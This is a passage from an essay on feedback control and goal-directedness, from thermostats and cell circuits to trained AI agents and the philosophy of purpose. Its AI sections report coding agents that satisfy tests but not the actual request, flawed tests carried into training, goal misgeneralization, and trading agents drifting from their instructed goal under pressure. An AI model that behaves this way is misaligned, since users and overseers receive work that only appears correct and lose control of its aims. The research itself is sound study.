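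Only 395 circuits did this reliably, and all of them used one of two designs. *Adaptive Responses Limited by Intrinsic Noise* compares simple versions of both. In each, a signal S raises the output A, and another protein, B, lowers it. In the negative feedback design, A activates B. In the other design, called an *incoherent feedforward loop*, S activates B directly, so S raises A but also lowers it through B.

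A small model shows how alike the two can be. Let A = S/B in both circuits, and let B change over time as follows:

| Design | How B changes |
|---|---|
| Feedforward | dB/dt = S − B |
| Feedback | dB/dt = AB − B |

If S, A and B all start at 1 and S then doubles, A jumps to 2 in both circuits, then falls back to 1 as B gradually rises to 2. The two circuits match at every moment because A = S/B, so AB = S and the two equations for B give the same result. We therefore can't tell which circuit we have by watching A, however we vary S.

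To tell them apart, we have to interfere with something other than the signal. Suppose that S stays at 1 and a drug halves the output, so that A = 0.5 × S/B:

| What we do | Feedforward | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Double S | A jumps to 2 and returns to 1 | A jumps to 2 and returns to 1 |
| Add a drug that halves A | A drops to 0.5 and stays there | A drops to 0.5 and returns to 1 |
| Hold A at 2 by some other means | B stays at 1 | B keeps rising |

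The drug lowers A, much as the open window lowers the temperature in our heated room. The feedforward circuit does not respond to the change in A, while the feedback circuit reduces B until A has recovered. Holding A at a fixed level tests the link from A to B directly. Experimenters can also alter the parts of the circuit. If B rose by only 80 per cent when S doubled, A would settle at about 1.11 instead of 1 in the feedforward circuit. Reeves (2019), in *The engineering principles of combining a transcriptional incoherent feedforward loop*, notes that engineers have to tune feedforward finely for this reason.

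In the feedback equation, B also helps to produce more of itself. *Adaptation with transcriptional regulation* found the same two designs in circuits that work by switching genes on and off, and there the feedback design works only if B activates itself in this way. This suggests that the self-activation isn't just a trick to make the two circuits match.

Mathematicians have since proved some of what the simulations suggested. *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* applies a theorem to *E. coli*. Under the theorem, a circuit must contain either negative feedback or an incoherent feedforward loop if its output changes and then turns back after an input goes up and stays up. The theorem doesn't determine which, but in the standard model of *E. coli* it is feedback. The cell adds small chemical tags to its receptors at a steady rate and removes them only from active receptors, so the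 number of tags stops changing at only one level of activity. This is integral control, like the heater's running total. But chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals, may work differently in other cells. *Cumulative dose responses for adapting biological systems* lists the chemotaxis of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among the processes that researchers have explained by feedforward.

Another result, the *internal model principle*, states that, under certain assumptions, a controller that succeeds against a whole class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version in which the controller receives its input from the thing it controls and also acts on it, so feedback is already assumed. We can therefore use the theorem to learn what a successful feedback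 controller contains, but not to infer from success that there is feedback.

### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that goes further than disturbing a result. Roughly, they count something as an agent if it would follow a different *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, in a world where its actions had different effects. Our heater's formula for its power is an example of a policy.

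Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability p and on the other side with probability 1 − p. There is cheese on the right with probability q, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

They set p at 0.75 and q at 0.9, so choosing right gives the mouse a 70 per cent chance. We can then change the ice, the cheese, or both:

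| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that is after the cheese should go left in the second and third rows but right in the fourth, where the two changes cancel out. A mouse that goes right because of an inborn preference will go right in all four rows.

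The mouse must have a chance to find out about the change. If we secretly move the cheese for a single trial, even a clever mouse will go to the wrong side. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish changes made before the system settles on a policy from changes made afterwards. An experimenter could keep the new conditions for many trials so that the mouse can learn, and then see which way it usually goes.

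The test can also help identify the target. A mouse that responds to the ice might want the cheese, or it might just want to be in the right-hand square. We could give it cheese half the time, wherever it ends up. A mouse that wants cheese should then stop responding to changes in the ice, because the ice no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, while a mouse that wants to be on the right should still respond. We couldn't learn this much about Scheffler's cat just by watching it crouch in front of a mousehole.

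A thermostat passes Powers's test but fails this one. If its heater began to cool the room, the thermostat would not change its rule. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known what the heater would do, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with* the process that created it as an agent. They say much the same of most AI systems trained by trial and error, which would follow a different policy only if someone retrained them.

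Including the designers helps explain why the thermostat suits its heater, but it runs together two things that an experiment can separate. To separate them, we can isolate the system from whatever made it, change the effects of its actions, and wait:

| System | Corrects the result with its existing rule | Changes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preset heater | no | only if its installer returns |
| Thermostat | yes | only if someone redesigns it |
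| Heater that updates its value of R at midnight | only from one day to the next | yes, but only the value of R |
| Mouse that learns about the ice | perhaps, if it can recover from a slip | yes |

If the installer can't adjust the preset heater, it will keep giving 2 kW. The mouse can change its behavior without anyone adjusting it. Experiments also need to rule out evolution, because if a population of mice changed its habits over fifty generations on the ice, selection could have caused the change without any mouse learning anything.

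The boundary between using a rule and changing it is not always clear. One objection, posted with a summary of *Discovering Agents* under the same title, is that people can change their policy in response to a single event. Someone who slips on ice once may decide to avoid it from then on. We could say that this person adopted a new policy, or that they always had a policy of avoiding ice after a slip. To apply the test, we have to decide beforehand what counts as the policy.

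Kenton and colleagues also prove that their method identifies agents correctly only under fairly strong assumptions. Every agent must always choose the best policy available to it, and the experimenter must be able to set every relevant relationship in the world. Both conditions can hold in a small simulation, but real mice make mistakes, so a mouse that doesn't switch may want the cheese but have failed to learn.

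### What a stored table can imitate

Even a perfect score on the mouse test doesn't prove that the mouse worked anything out. A toy mouse with two sensors could pass if it contained this table:

| Ice | Cheese | Choose |
|---|---|---|
| usually ends up where it chose | usually on the right | right |
| usually slips to the other side | usually on the right | left |
| usually ends up where it chose | usually on the left | left |
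| usually slips to the other side | usually on the left | right |

These four lines cover every value of p and q except exactly one half, when it doesn't matter which way the mouse goes. The toy mouse is adapted to the test as an arrow is to its flight, because somebody worked out the answers beforehand. A harder test with more actions and more kinds of change would need a longer table. But a finite number of tests has a finite number of results, and a large enough table could produce all of them.

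*A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (Powers, Clark and McFarland, 1960) describes a related limit. An outside observer can identify feedback that passes through the environment, but not feedback that stays entirely inside a system, because another system with no internal loops could behave in exactly the same way. The throwing machines were an example, since we could not tell for certain from any number of throws which one had a loop inside.

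Experimenters can still make it very unlikely that a person is relying on a table of handle movements. When Powers used disturbances that followed a regular wave, a critic suggested that the people in his experiments had memorized them. Powers replaced the wave with random numbers from a program that would repeat itself only after 37,000 hours. If such a disturbance takes one of ten values and changes every two and a half seconds, a one-minute run has 24 values, so there are 10²⁴ possible runs. A table covering all of them would be enormous, and someone who couldn't see the cursor couldn't use it, because they wouldn't know which run they were in.

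Some tables are feedback controllers. Suppose we replace the proportional heater's formula with a table that gives the right power for every indoor temperature. The heater still senses the room, its power still affects the next reading, and it still responds when someone opens a window. A table only imitates feedback if it doesn't use the result, here the indoor temperature, as an input. We can then detect the imitation with a disturbance that the table's author didn't foresee.

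## Do trained AI models steer toward targets?

Once trained, a feedforward neural network works much like one of these tables, because it turns each input into an output by a fixed rule. In *The Purpose of Purpose*, Worley traces the apparent purpose of such a model to feedback during training. But a model can also be part of a feedback loop while people are using it, and its internal calculations may contain another.

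| Loop | What it senses | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Training | errors in the model's outputs | the model's weights |
| Use | the results of the model's actions | its next actions |
| Internal | the predicted results of a plan | the plan |

### From training to use

A network's *weights* are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Suppose the heater with the outdoor thermometer runs on a network with only one weight, w:

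P = w(20 − T_out)

The right value for our room is 0.1, but the network starts at 0.05. When it is 0 °C outside, it gives 1 kW instead of the 2 kW that the room needs. After each attempt, a training program adjusts the weight:

new w = w + 0.00125 × (20 − T_out) × error

The error here is the missing power in kilowatts. The weight rises to 0.075 and the heater gives 1.5 kW. Then the weight rises to 0.0875, and so on. Each round halves the error, so after ten rounds it is about a thousandth of a kilowatt. Engineers use more elaborate versions of this method, called *gradient descent*, to train networks with billions of weights.

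This is negative feedback, because if someone overwrote the weight halfway through training, later rounds would bring it back to 0.1. But the loop ends when training does, leaving the feedforward heater, which still can't respond to an open window. So Worley is right that there was feedback, but it only adapted the network to its job, and the finished network doesn't steer.

The network can join a new loop if its outputs affect its later inputs, as in a coding agent. A coding agent combines a language model, a network that writes text one small piece at a time, with software that runs the model's commands and adds the results to its input. Suppose a function should average a list of numbers but only adds them up. A test checks whether the function returns 3 for the numbers 2 and 4, and the test output shows that it returned 6. The model changes the function to divide the sum by 4, and the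 test output shows 1.5. The model then changes it to divide by the length of the list, and the test passes.

The model's weights stay the same, and signals still pass through the network in one direction each time it writes a piece of text. But the test now acts as a sensor, the model as a controller, and the function as the system they steer. If a colleague breaks the function next week, the agent can repair it again by rerunning the test and fixing the code.

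An agent that receives feedback might do better on its second attempt merely because it is a second attempt. To separate the two effects, *Trace2Eval* (2026) had coding agents try again from the same first version of a program, with either a list of the program's weaknesses or only the original request. Average scores rose even without the list, but they rose more with it.

Better sensing can help agents complete many more tasks. In *Fly-by-Code* (2026), agents wrote programs for a simulated flying robot that handles objects. They completed 31.7 per cent of the tasks with feedback only from the end of each attempt, 48.3 per cent with a record of the whole run, and 75 per cent when they could also choose new viewpoints and touch things to find out what had gone wrong.

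The same test can provide feedback in two loops. When a coding agent is in use, a failed test leads to a change in the program. In training, it leads to a change in the agent's weights, because developers run the test at the end of an attempt and use the result as a reward (*SWE-RM*, 2025). *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a passing test shows only that the current software works. Finding out whether the agent itself has improved requires trying it on later tasks.

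### The test and the target

A function that always returned 3 would also pass our test. Like the thermometer beside the lamp, the test can fail to show an error when the result is wrong. The subtitle of *Building to the Test* (2026) says that coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested".

If the same test provides the reward in training, the mistake can get into the weights. *ExecCritic* (2026) warns of this because model-written tests can encode the wrong target. An agent trained on such tests solved 67.6 per cent of a standard set of programming problems before revising its work and 70.9 per cent after. With reliable tests in training, the figures were 68.3 per cent before and 72.6 per cent after.

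Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave AI safety researchers a vocabulary for such mismatches. They distinguished a system's "purpose", which is what it is optimized to do, from its "goal", which is what it optimizes for. This resembles the distinction between purpose and telos in Worley's draft chapter, but for Hubinger and colleagues a goal requires an internal search rather than feedback. Demski was responding to their definition, which excludes the bottle cap because the search happened in its designer's head.

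Training searches through possible weights, so "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training algorithm the *base optimizer*. If training produces a network that searches through possible plans, that network is a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective can differ from the one used in training, as long as both lead to good results in training. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in these mazes. If someone then paints the doors blue and adds other red objects, the agent may go to a door or to a red object.

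Hubinger and colleagues compared such a network with people, whom evolution produced but who often plan for ends other than having descendants.

### After the coin moved

Researchers soon produced real cases like the imaginary door example. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained feedforward networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the character usually still ran to the end, avoiding obstacles along the way.

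The agent did sometimes pick up the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which an agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, presumably because the coin often lay in its path.

Training had steered toward the coin in the sense that only the coin gave a reward. But training can correct only errors that occur, and while the coin was always at the end of the level, running to the end caused none. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level if its training coins were spread over the last fifth.

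It is less clear what the original agent was steering toward, if anything. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the character went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. So the wall wasn't its target, and running right may not have involved a target at all. Like the goose that keeps drawing her bill back after the egg has gone, the agent may have combined a preset movement with corrections for obstacles.

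Another of their experiments gives better evidence of a target. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, then put the cheese elsewhere. The agent still went to the corner. The mazes varied, so it couldn't have got there by always moving in one direction or repeating a memorized route. The agent showed what Nagel called plasticity, which is reaching one place by many routes, although its designers had intended it to go to the cheese.

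In a third game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were worth collecting. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

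These agents would fail the changed-policy test from the last section. The experiments also don't show that the networks were searching through plans, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that they did not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A fixed rule that assigns a move to each picture of the maze could produce the same behaviour, so we have to look inside the networks to find out whether they search.

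### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies both a model's behaviour and its internal states. The project's announcement, *Introducing Project Telos*, links the work to Wiener's cybernetics and uses a thermostat as an example of something with a goal.

Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. At each step, the model received a text map of a square grid showing walls, its own position and the goal, and chose to go up, down, left or right. They made 300 grids with five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each.

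On the smallest grids (7 squares wide), 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest path, compared with 79 per cent on the largest (15 squares wide). It made no mistakes in grids without internal walls, but only 67 per cent of its moves were right in the most maze-like grids.

These failures don't have to mean that the model had no goal, because it may simply have been bad at mazes. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this problem by measuring a model's abilities on smaller tasks first, then asking how fully it uses them toward a goal. They found that most of the models they tested fell short of full use. (Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively.)

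Arghal and colleagues then changed the grids without making them harder, by mirroring them, rotating them, flipping them along the diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the position of the goal rather than following a habit such as going right. It also suggests that the model would recover if someone moved it to another square halfway through, since each new map is in effect a new starting position.

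A useless key diverted the model more. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short, it took the one with the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

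To study the model's internal states, they used *probes*, small separate networks trained to extract particular information from a larger network's activity. One probe reconstructed the grid with about 70 per cent of squares correct. It located the agent and the goal to within about two squares on average, but was worse at finding walls.

The model's moves were right on this reconstructed grid 82.5 per cent of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58 per cent would have been right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

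I'm less sure, because even more of the moves, about 87 per cent, fit the real grid. Between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed grid were right on the real one, depending on its size. The model evidently used information that the probe missed, so the reconstruction is only a rough guide to how the model represented the grid.

Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for a random guess. It predicted longer sequences better before the reasoning than after. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guesses, though random guesses are easy to beat because paths often go straight for several squares.

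The network contained this information but may not have used it. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it did by copying in internal activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once could change it, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. They accept that the causal link remains unproven.

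The study covers one model and one kind of task, with the whole grid visible. In early trials with part of the grid hidden, GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger GPT-5.1 both retraced their steps and moved toward known dead ends, so Arghal and colleagues left that version for later work.

### Plans that change what a network does

Stronger causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has internal loops, because its three layers run three times before each move and use their earlier results as inputs, but nobody programmed it to plan.

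Bush and colleagues' probes could predict which squares the agent would cross and where it would push the boxes. Parts of a route grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares until they met. If a route turned out to be blocked, the agent replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its plans matched its later actions more closely.

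The researchers then altered the agent's plans in 200 puzzles that each had a short and a long route. They added one signal to the network that marked the short route as one the agent would never take, and another that directed it toward the long route. When they added these signals to the most responsive layer, the agent took the long route and solved the puzzle 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for random signals of similar strength. A similar change to the route of a box worked 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for random signals.

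Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. The network stores its plans in channels, each with one number for every square of the board. A high number in a "down" channel means a box on that square will go down. The network's connections extend the route one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that a different route can replace it.

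When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the stored information from 37 of these channels, chosen at random, the network's success rate fell by 41 per cent. Doing the same to 37 other channels reduced it by only 10.5 per cent.

Like the second throwing machine, which adjusted a simulated throw until it reached the box, the Sokoban network corrects its plan before acting on it. But it also sees the board again after every move, so it can respond to changes in the puzzle. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it changes its plan when walls appear or disappear.

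The evidence from language models is more mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", the model activated a representation of "rabbit" before writing the second line. Changing that representation changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

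*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines a model as planning a word if an internal representation of the word causes the model to write it later and also shapes the words before it. Being able to predict the word from the model's activity isn't enough. For example, we could predict the future outputs of a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though it wouldn't need a plan.

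Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", a model has to take account of a word it hasn't written yet. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this reliably, choosing "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Suppressing its representation of the planned word made "an" less likely. But even the larger models they tested rarely shaped a line of a rhyming couplet to fit the rhyme at its end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that information about a plan can be present in a model without affecting what the model writes.

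A planned word such as "rabbit" may serve as a target, but feedback also requires comparing the line so far with that target and adjusting the words that follow. One test would be to replace a word halfway through the line and see whether the model adapts the rest to end on "rabbit". If it did, the correction would probably pass through the text, since each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. This would be feedback during use, even though the model had chosen the target internally.

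### Recovering a lost goal

If a model steers toward a goal, it should also return to the goal after something has pushed it off course. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, built a stock-trading simulation that makes this testable. An agent has instructions to maximize profit, for example, while news and messages from other people urge it to reduce emissions instead. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the simulation with newer models and measured drift as

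drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (right − wrong)/total

where "right" is the money in stocks that serve the goal and "wrong" is the money in stocks that serve the competing one. If an agent has 80 dollars in the right stocks and 20 in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.2.

GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted under this pressure. The newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps, but this is weak evidence that they corrected errors, because a model that bought the right stocks each time would have no errors to correct. So Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and then had a newer model take over for ten. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift.

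In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps reducing emissions and was then supposed to switch to profit. After another ten steps, a newer model took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited, so they stopped adding to the error without correcting what had already built up.

Some of this may come from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the instructions explicitly required it to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Before that, its target may have differed from the one its designers intended.

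Menon and colleagues also changed the goal after 15 steps, which is like turning the dial on a thermostat. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, while a version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually switched. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

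### Where the steering happens

Training certainly uses a feedback loop, because engineers build it, but that loop steers the model's weights, not the finished model's behaviour. There is also evidence that trained models steer by feedback in use, at least when they are agents that receive the results of their actions, although they may steer toward the wrong target or fail to undo errors they inherit. Researchers have good evidence of an internal loop in the Sokoban networks, where they could see plans being corrected and could change the agent's route by changing its plan. There is good evidence that some language models plan a few words ahead, but not yet that they correct those plans through an internal feedback loop.

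## Is purpose in the system or in the description of it?

Whether a trained network steers toward anything depends on how much we count as part of the system. The system could be the network alone, the network with the tests it runs, or the network with the engineers who train it. A heating system has the same ambiguity, and its numbers are easier to follow.

### One heater, three boundaries

The room with the integral-control heater set to 20 °C could belong to a household that can afford 144 dollars a month for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In a 30-day month that averages 0 °C outside, the heater averages 2 kW, which costs exactly 144 dollars.

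Suppose we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone. Heat reaches its thermometer from outside, and it sends a signal to the heater. The thermostat holds its own reading at 20 °C, and would probably do the same in a laboratory if we connected it to a small heated box. With the boundary drawn this way, the lamp beside the thermometer is just another disturbance.

If we include the room in the system, the target is the air temperature. The lamp then counts as a fault in the system's own sensor, and that fault leaves the room at 15 °C.

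If we include the people and their bills in the system, the target changes again. Suppose the weather cools to an average of −2 °C. At a setting of 20 °C, the heater needs 2.2 kW and the month's bill is 158.40 dollars. Someone sees the bill and turns the dial down to 18 °C. If the next month is equally cold, the bill returns to 144 dollars. The household has let the room get a degree colder for each degree that the weather got colder, which a thermostat normally prevents. If the price rose to 11 cents in 0 °C weather, they would turn the dial down to about 18.2 °C and use less electricity, so they are holding their spending steady rather than their consumption.

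| Boundary | What it holds steady | Disturbances it corrects | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | its reading, at 20 °C | weather, windows, lamps | hours |
| Thermostat and room | the air, at 20 °C | weather, windows | hours |
| Household with its bills | spending, at 144 dollars a month | weather, prices | two months |

The time span matters even if we don't change the boundary. Over a day, the heater's power varies while the room's temperature hardly changes, but over a winter, the temperature follows the weather while the average power hardly changes, so someone who saw only monthly averages might not realize that the house had a thermostat.

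We also have to say which disturbances count. If the heater can supply at most 5.5 kW, it can hold the room at 20 °C until the outside temperature falls below −35 °C with the window shut, or −7.5 °C with it open. And we have to choose an output, since a heater that keeps the air at a constant temperature also keeps a metal curtain rod at a constant length.

### Does the definition go round in a circle?

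In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can judge whether something is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of choices about where the system ends, how to tell whether it is the source of its own actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. They illustrate the first choice with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. The last choice determines whether the thermostat adapts. It does if any response to a new temperature counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

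Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes further than their argument requires. Someone walking forward at 5 km/h on a train going 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. We can choose either frame, but the person isn't moving at 50 km/h in either. Similarly, we can choose whether to ask about the thermostat or the household, but we can still get the answer to either question wrong.

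Worley's *The Teleological Mechanism* notes that a plant is passive if we trace its energy to the sun, but active if we look at the energy it has stored. When a reader pressed the point in the comments, Worley replied that where we draw boundaries is "a free variable that has to be fixed, ironically, by telos", meaning purpose.

This account of purpose looks circular. A thing has a purpose if it contains a suitable feedback loop, but whether it contains one depends on where we draw its boundary, and where we draw the boundary depends on purpose. If that means the thing's own purpose, the circle is vicious, because we would have to know what a thermostat is for before we could find out what it is for. If it means the observer's purpose, we get a regress, because the observer has a purpose only relative to some boundary, and someone else must have a purpose for drawing that boundary.

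We can avoid both problems by stating the boundary in the claim. A surveyor may measure a hill from the valley floor because she wants to build a road, but her reason is not part of the hill's height. Similarly, an observer's purpose may explain why they ask about the household and not the thermostat, but the claim "relative to this boundary, the system holds its spending at 144 dollars a month" is only about the boundary and what happens inside and outside it.

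The drawback is that we can no longer speak of *the* purpose of a thing. Worley's claim that purpose is feedback optimizing for a target would have to become a claim about purpose relative to a boundary. *The Purpose of Purpose* comes close to this when it says that a spoon is not a feedback system at the level of abstraction we use to talk about spoons.

### Discovered, useful or projected

Nagel thought that we discover purposes. Tugby explains that, for Nagel, being goal-directed is a "here-and-now" property that a system has because of how its parts work together. The system's history doesn't matter, so a thermostat whose parts came together by accident could still have a goal. Nagel hoped to define this property without using words for purpose. Tugby doubts that this is possible, and argues that teleological properties are real features of the world that can't be reduced to anything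 else.

A realist of either kind still needs boundaries. Tugby discusses the philosopher Alexander Bird's example of a pile of uranium above a certain mass, which has a disposition to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods that prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation. The pile keeps its disposition because the rods don't change the pile itself. But if we treat the pile and rods as one object, that object has no such disposition. Nobody concludes from this that radioactivity is a matter of interpretation, so we don't have a good reason to deny that goals are real just because they depend on where we draw a boundary.

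The philosopher Daniel Dennett says we can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He calls the last of these the *intentional stance*. According to Okasha, Dennett thinks there is no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one did, so we should ask only whether the stance is useful.

Describing an animal as having a purpose can help biologists find things to test. When a predator approaches, a piping plover may pretend to have a broken wing and lead it away from her young. Carolyn Ristau found that the display responds closely to the predator's position and movements. If we assume the plover wants to lead the predator away, we might predict that she will come back and try again when it stops following her, and we could then see whether she does.

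But usefulness depends on who is using the stance. A child may find it helpful to think that the thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an engineer with the wiring diagram gains nothing by it. It would be odd if the thermostat had a goal for the child but none for the engineer. Dennett can reply that the child has noticed a real pattern, since the room returns to 20 °C after all sorts of disturbances, and an engineer who overlooked it would be missing something. That is a good reply, but it brings Dennett's view closer to Nagel's.

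The third possibility is that people project purposes onto processes that have little in common. Okasha takes this seriously for three reasons:

- Biologists talk about functions all the time but seldom use the term "goal-directed".
- The processes that philosophers call goal-directed are very different. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg tells us nothing about how a salmon finds its stream.
- Psychologists have found that people tend from an early age to see intentions where there are none.

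Perhaps a firefly's mating display and a tadpole's growth into a frog have in common only that both remind us of someone trying to do something. The ethologist David McFarland went further, holding that even our belief in our own goals is a delusion that evolved by natural selection.

Worley also thinks that people need training not to see purpose everywhere. This weakens the argument that we can find feedback whenever something *seems* to have a purpose, because the appearance of purpose may come from us.

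Okasha's second reason is the most important, but it isn't quite right about feedback. Wiener and Bigelow predicted purpose tremor from what they knew about a ship's steering engine, which has little in common with a human hand except the feedback loop. A tendency to see too many purposes doesn't show that none exist. Feedback loops may well form a natural kind, but people call a wider class of things purposeful, including growing tadpoles, erratic human projects and signed wills. The projection view is more plausible for that whole class.

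### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this measure, a mouse is directed toward cheese to the extent that we can predict its moves by assuming it is trying to get cheese.

If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good, so a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one. Every route is also equally good if we replace the cheese with a black hole that draws the mouse in whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse is then "collecting" black holes depends on how we set up the model.

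A more general difficulty is deciding how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can add another condition to any description of a goal, and the behaviour we have seen may fit both versions. With two mice, each one's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out.

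Looking inside the system may not settle the question, because different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They also point out that a goal may depend on the outside world. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They conclude that measures of goal-directedness reflect how well a system fits the model we are using, not an underlying property of the system.

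The experiment with the networks is weak evidence for this. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the classifier may have been the wrong kind to detect the difference. One could presumably tell the networks apart by testing which task's examples each one sorted correctly, so the difference was there even though the classifier couldn't detect it in the weights.

The best reply to the main argument is to accept that the observer chooses which goal to test for, but not what the test shows. MacDermott and colleagues had already shown that, on their measure, a system can't be directed toward something it can't affect, which deals with the case of the empty maze. We can test whether the mouse is after cheese by putting some in, and whether any cheese will do by swapping one piece for another. Each more specific description of the goal predicts a different response to some change, and the mouse may not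 respond as we hoped.

This doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because we can always think of another condition. According to Arghal and colleagues, experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent can see everything relevant, always does what is best for its goal, generalizes perfectly to new environments, and acts in environments that the experimenter can design. They doubt that these assumptions hold for language models. In practice, experiments rule out many descriptions of a goal but leave several possible. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

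### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Conant and Ashby (1970) seem to claim in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, that every successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. If that were true, we could look for the model and perhaps infer the system's purpose from it without asking an observer.

They consider a regulator that chooses an action while the rest of the system is in some state, and the two together determine an outcome. They measure success by the *entropy* of the outcomes,

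H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each outcome. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulator is the one that makes it as small as possible.

Suppose that it is 0 °C outside on half of all days and −10 °C on the other half, and that our heater has three settings:

| Outdoors | 1 kW | 2 kW | 3 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
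| 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
| −10 °C | 0 °C | 10 °C | 20 °C |

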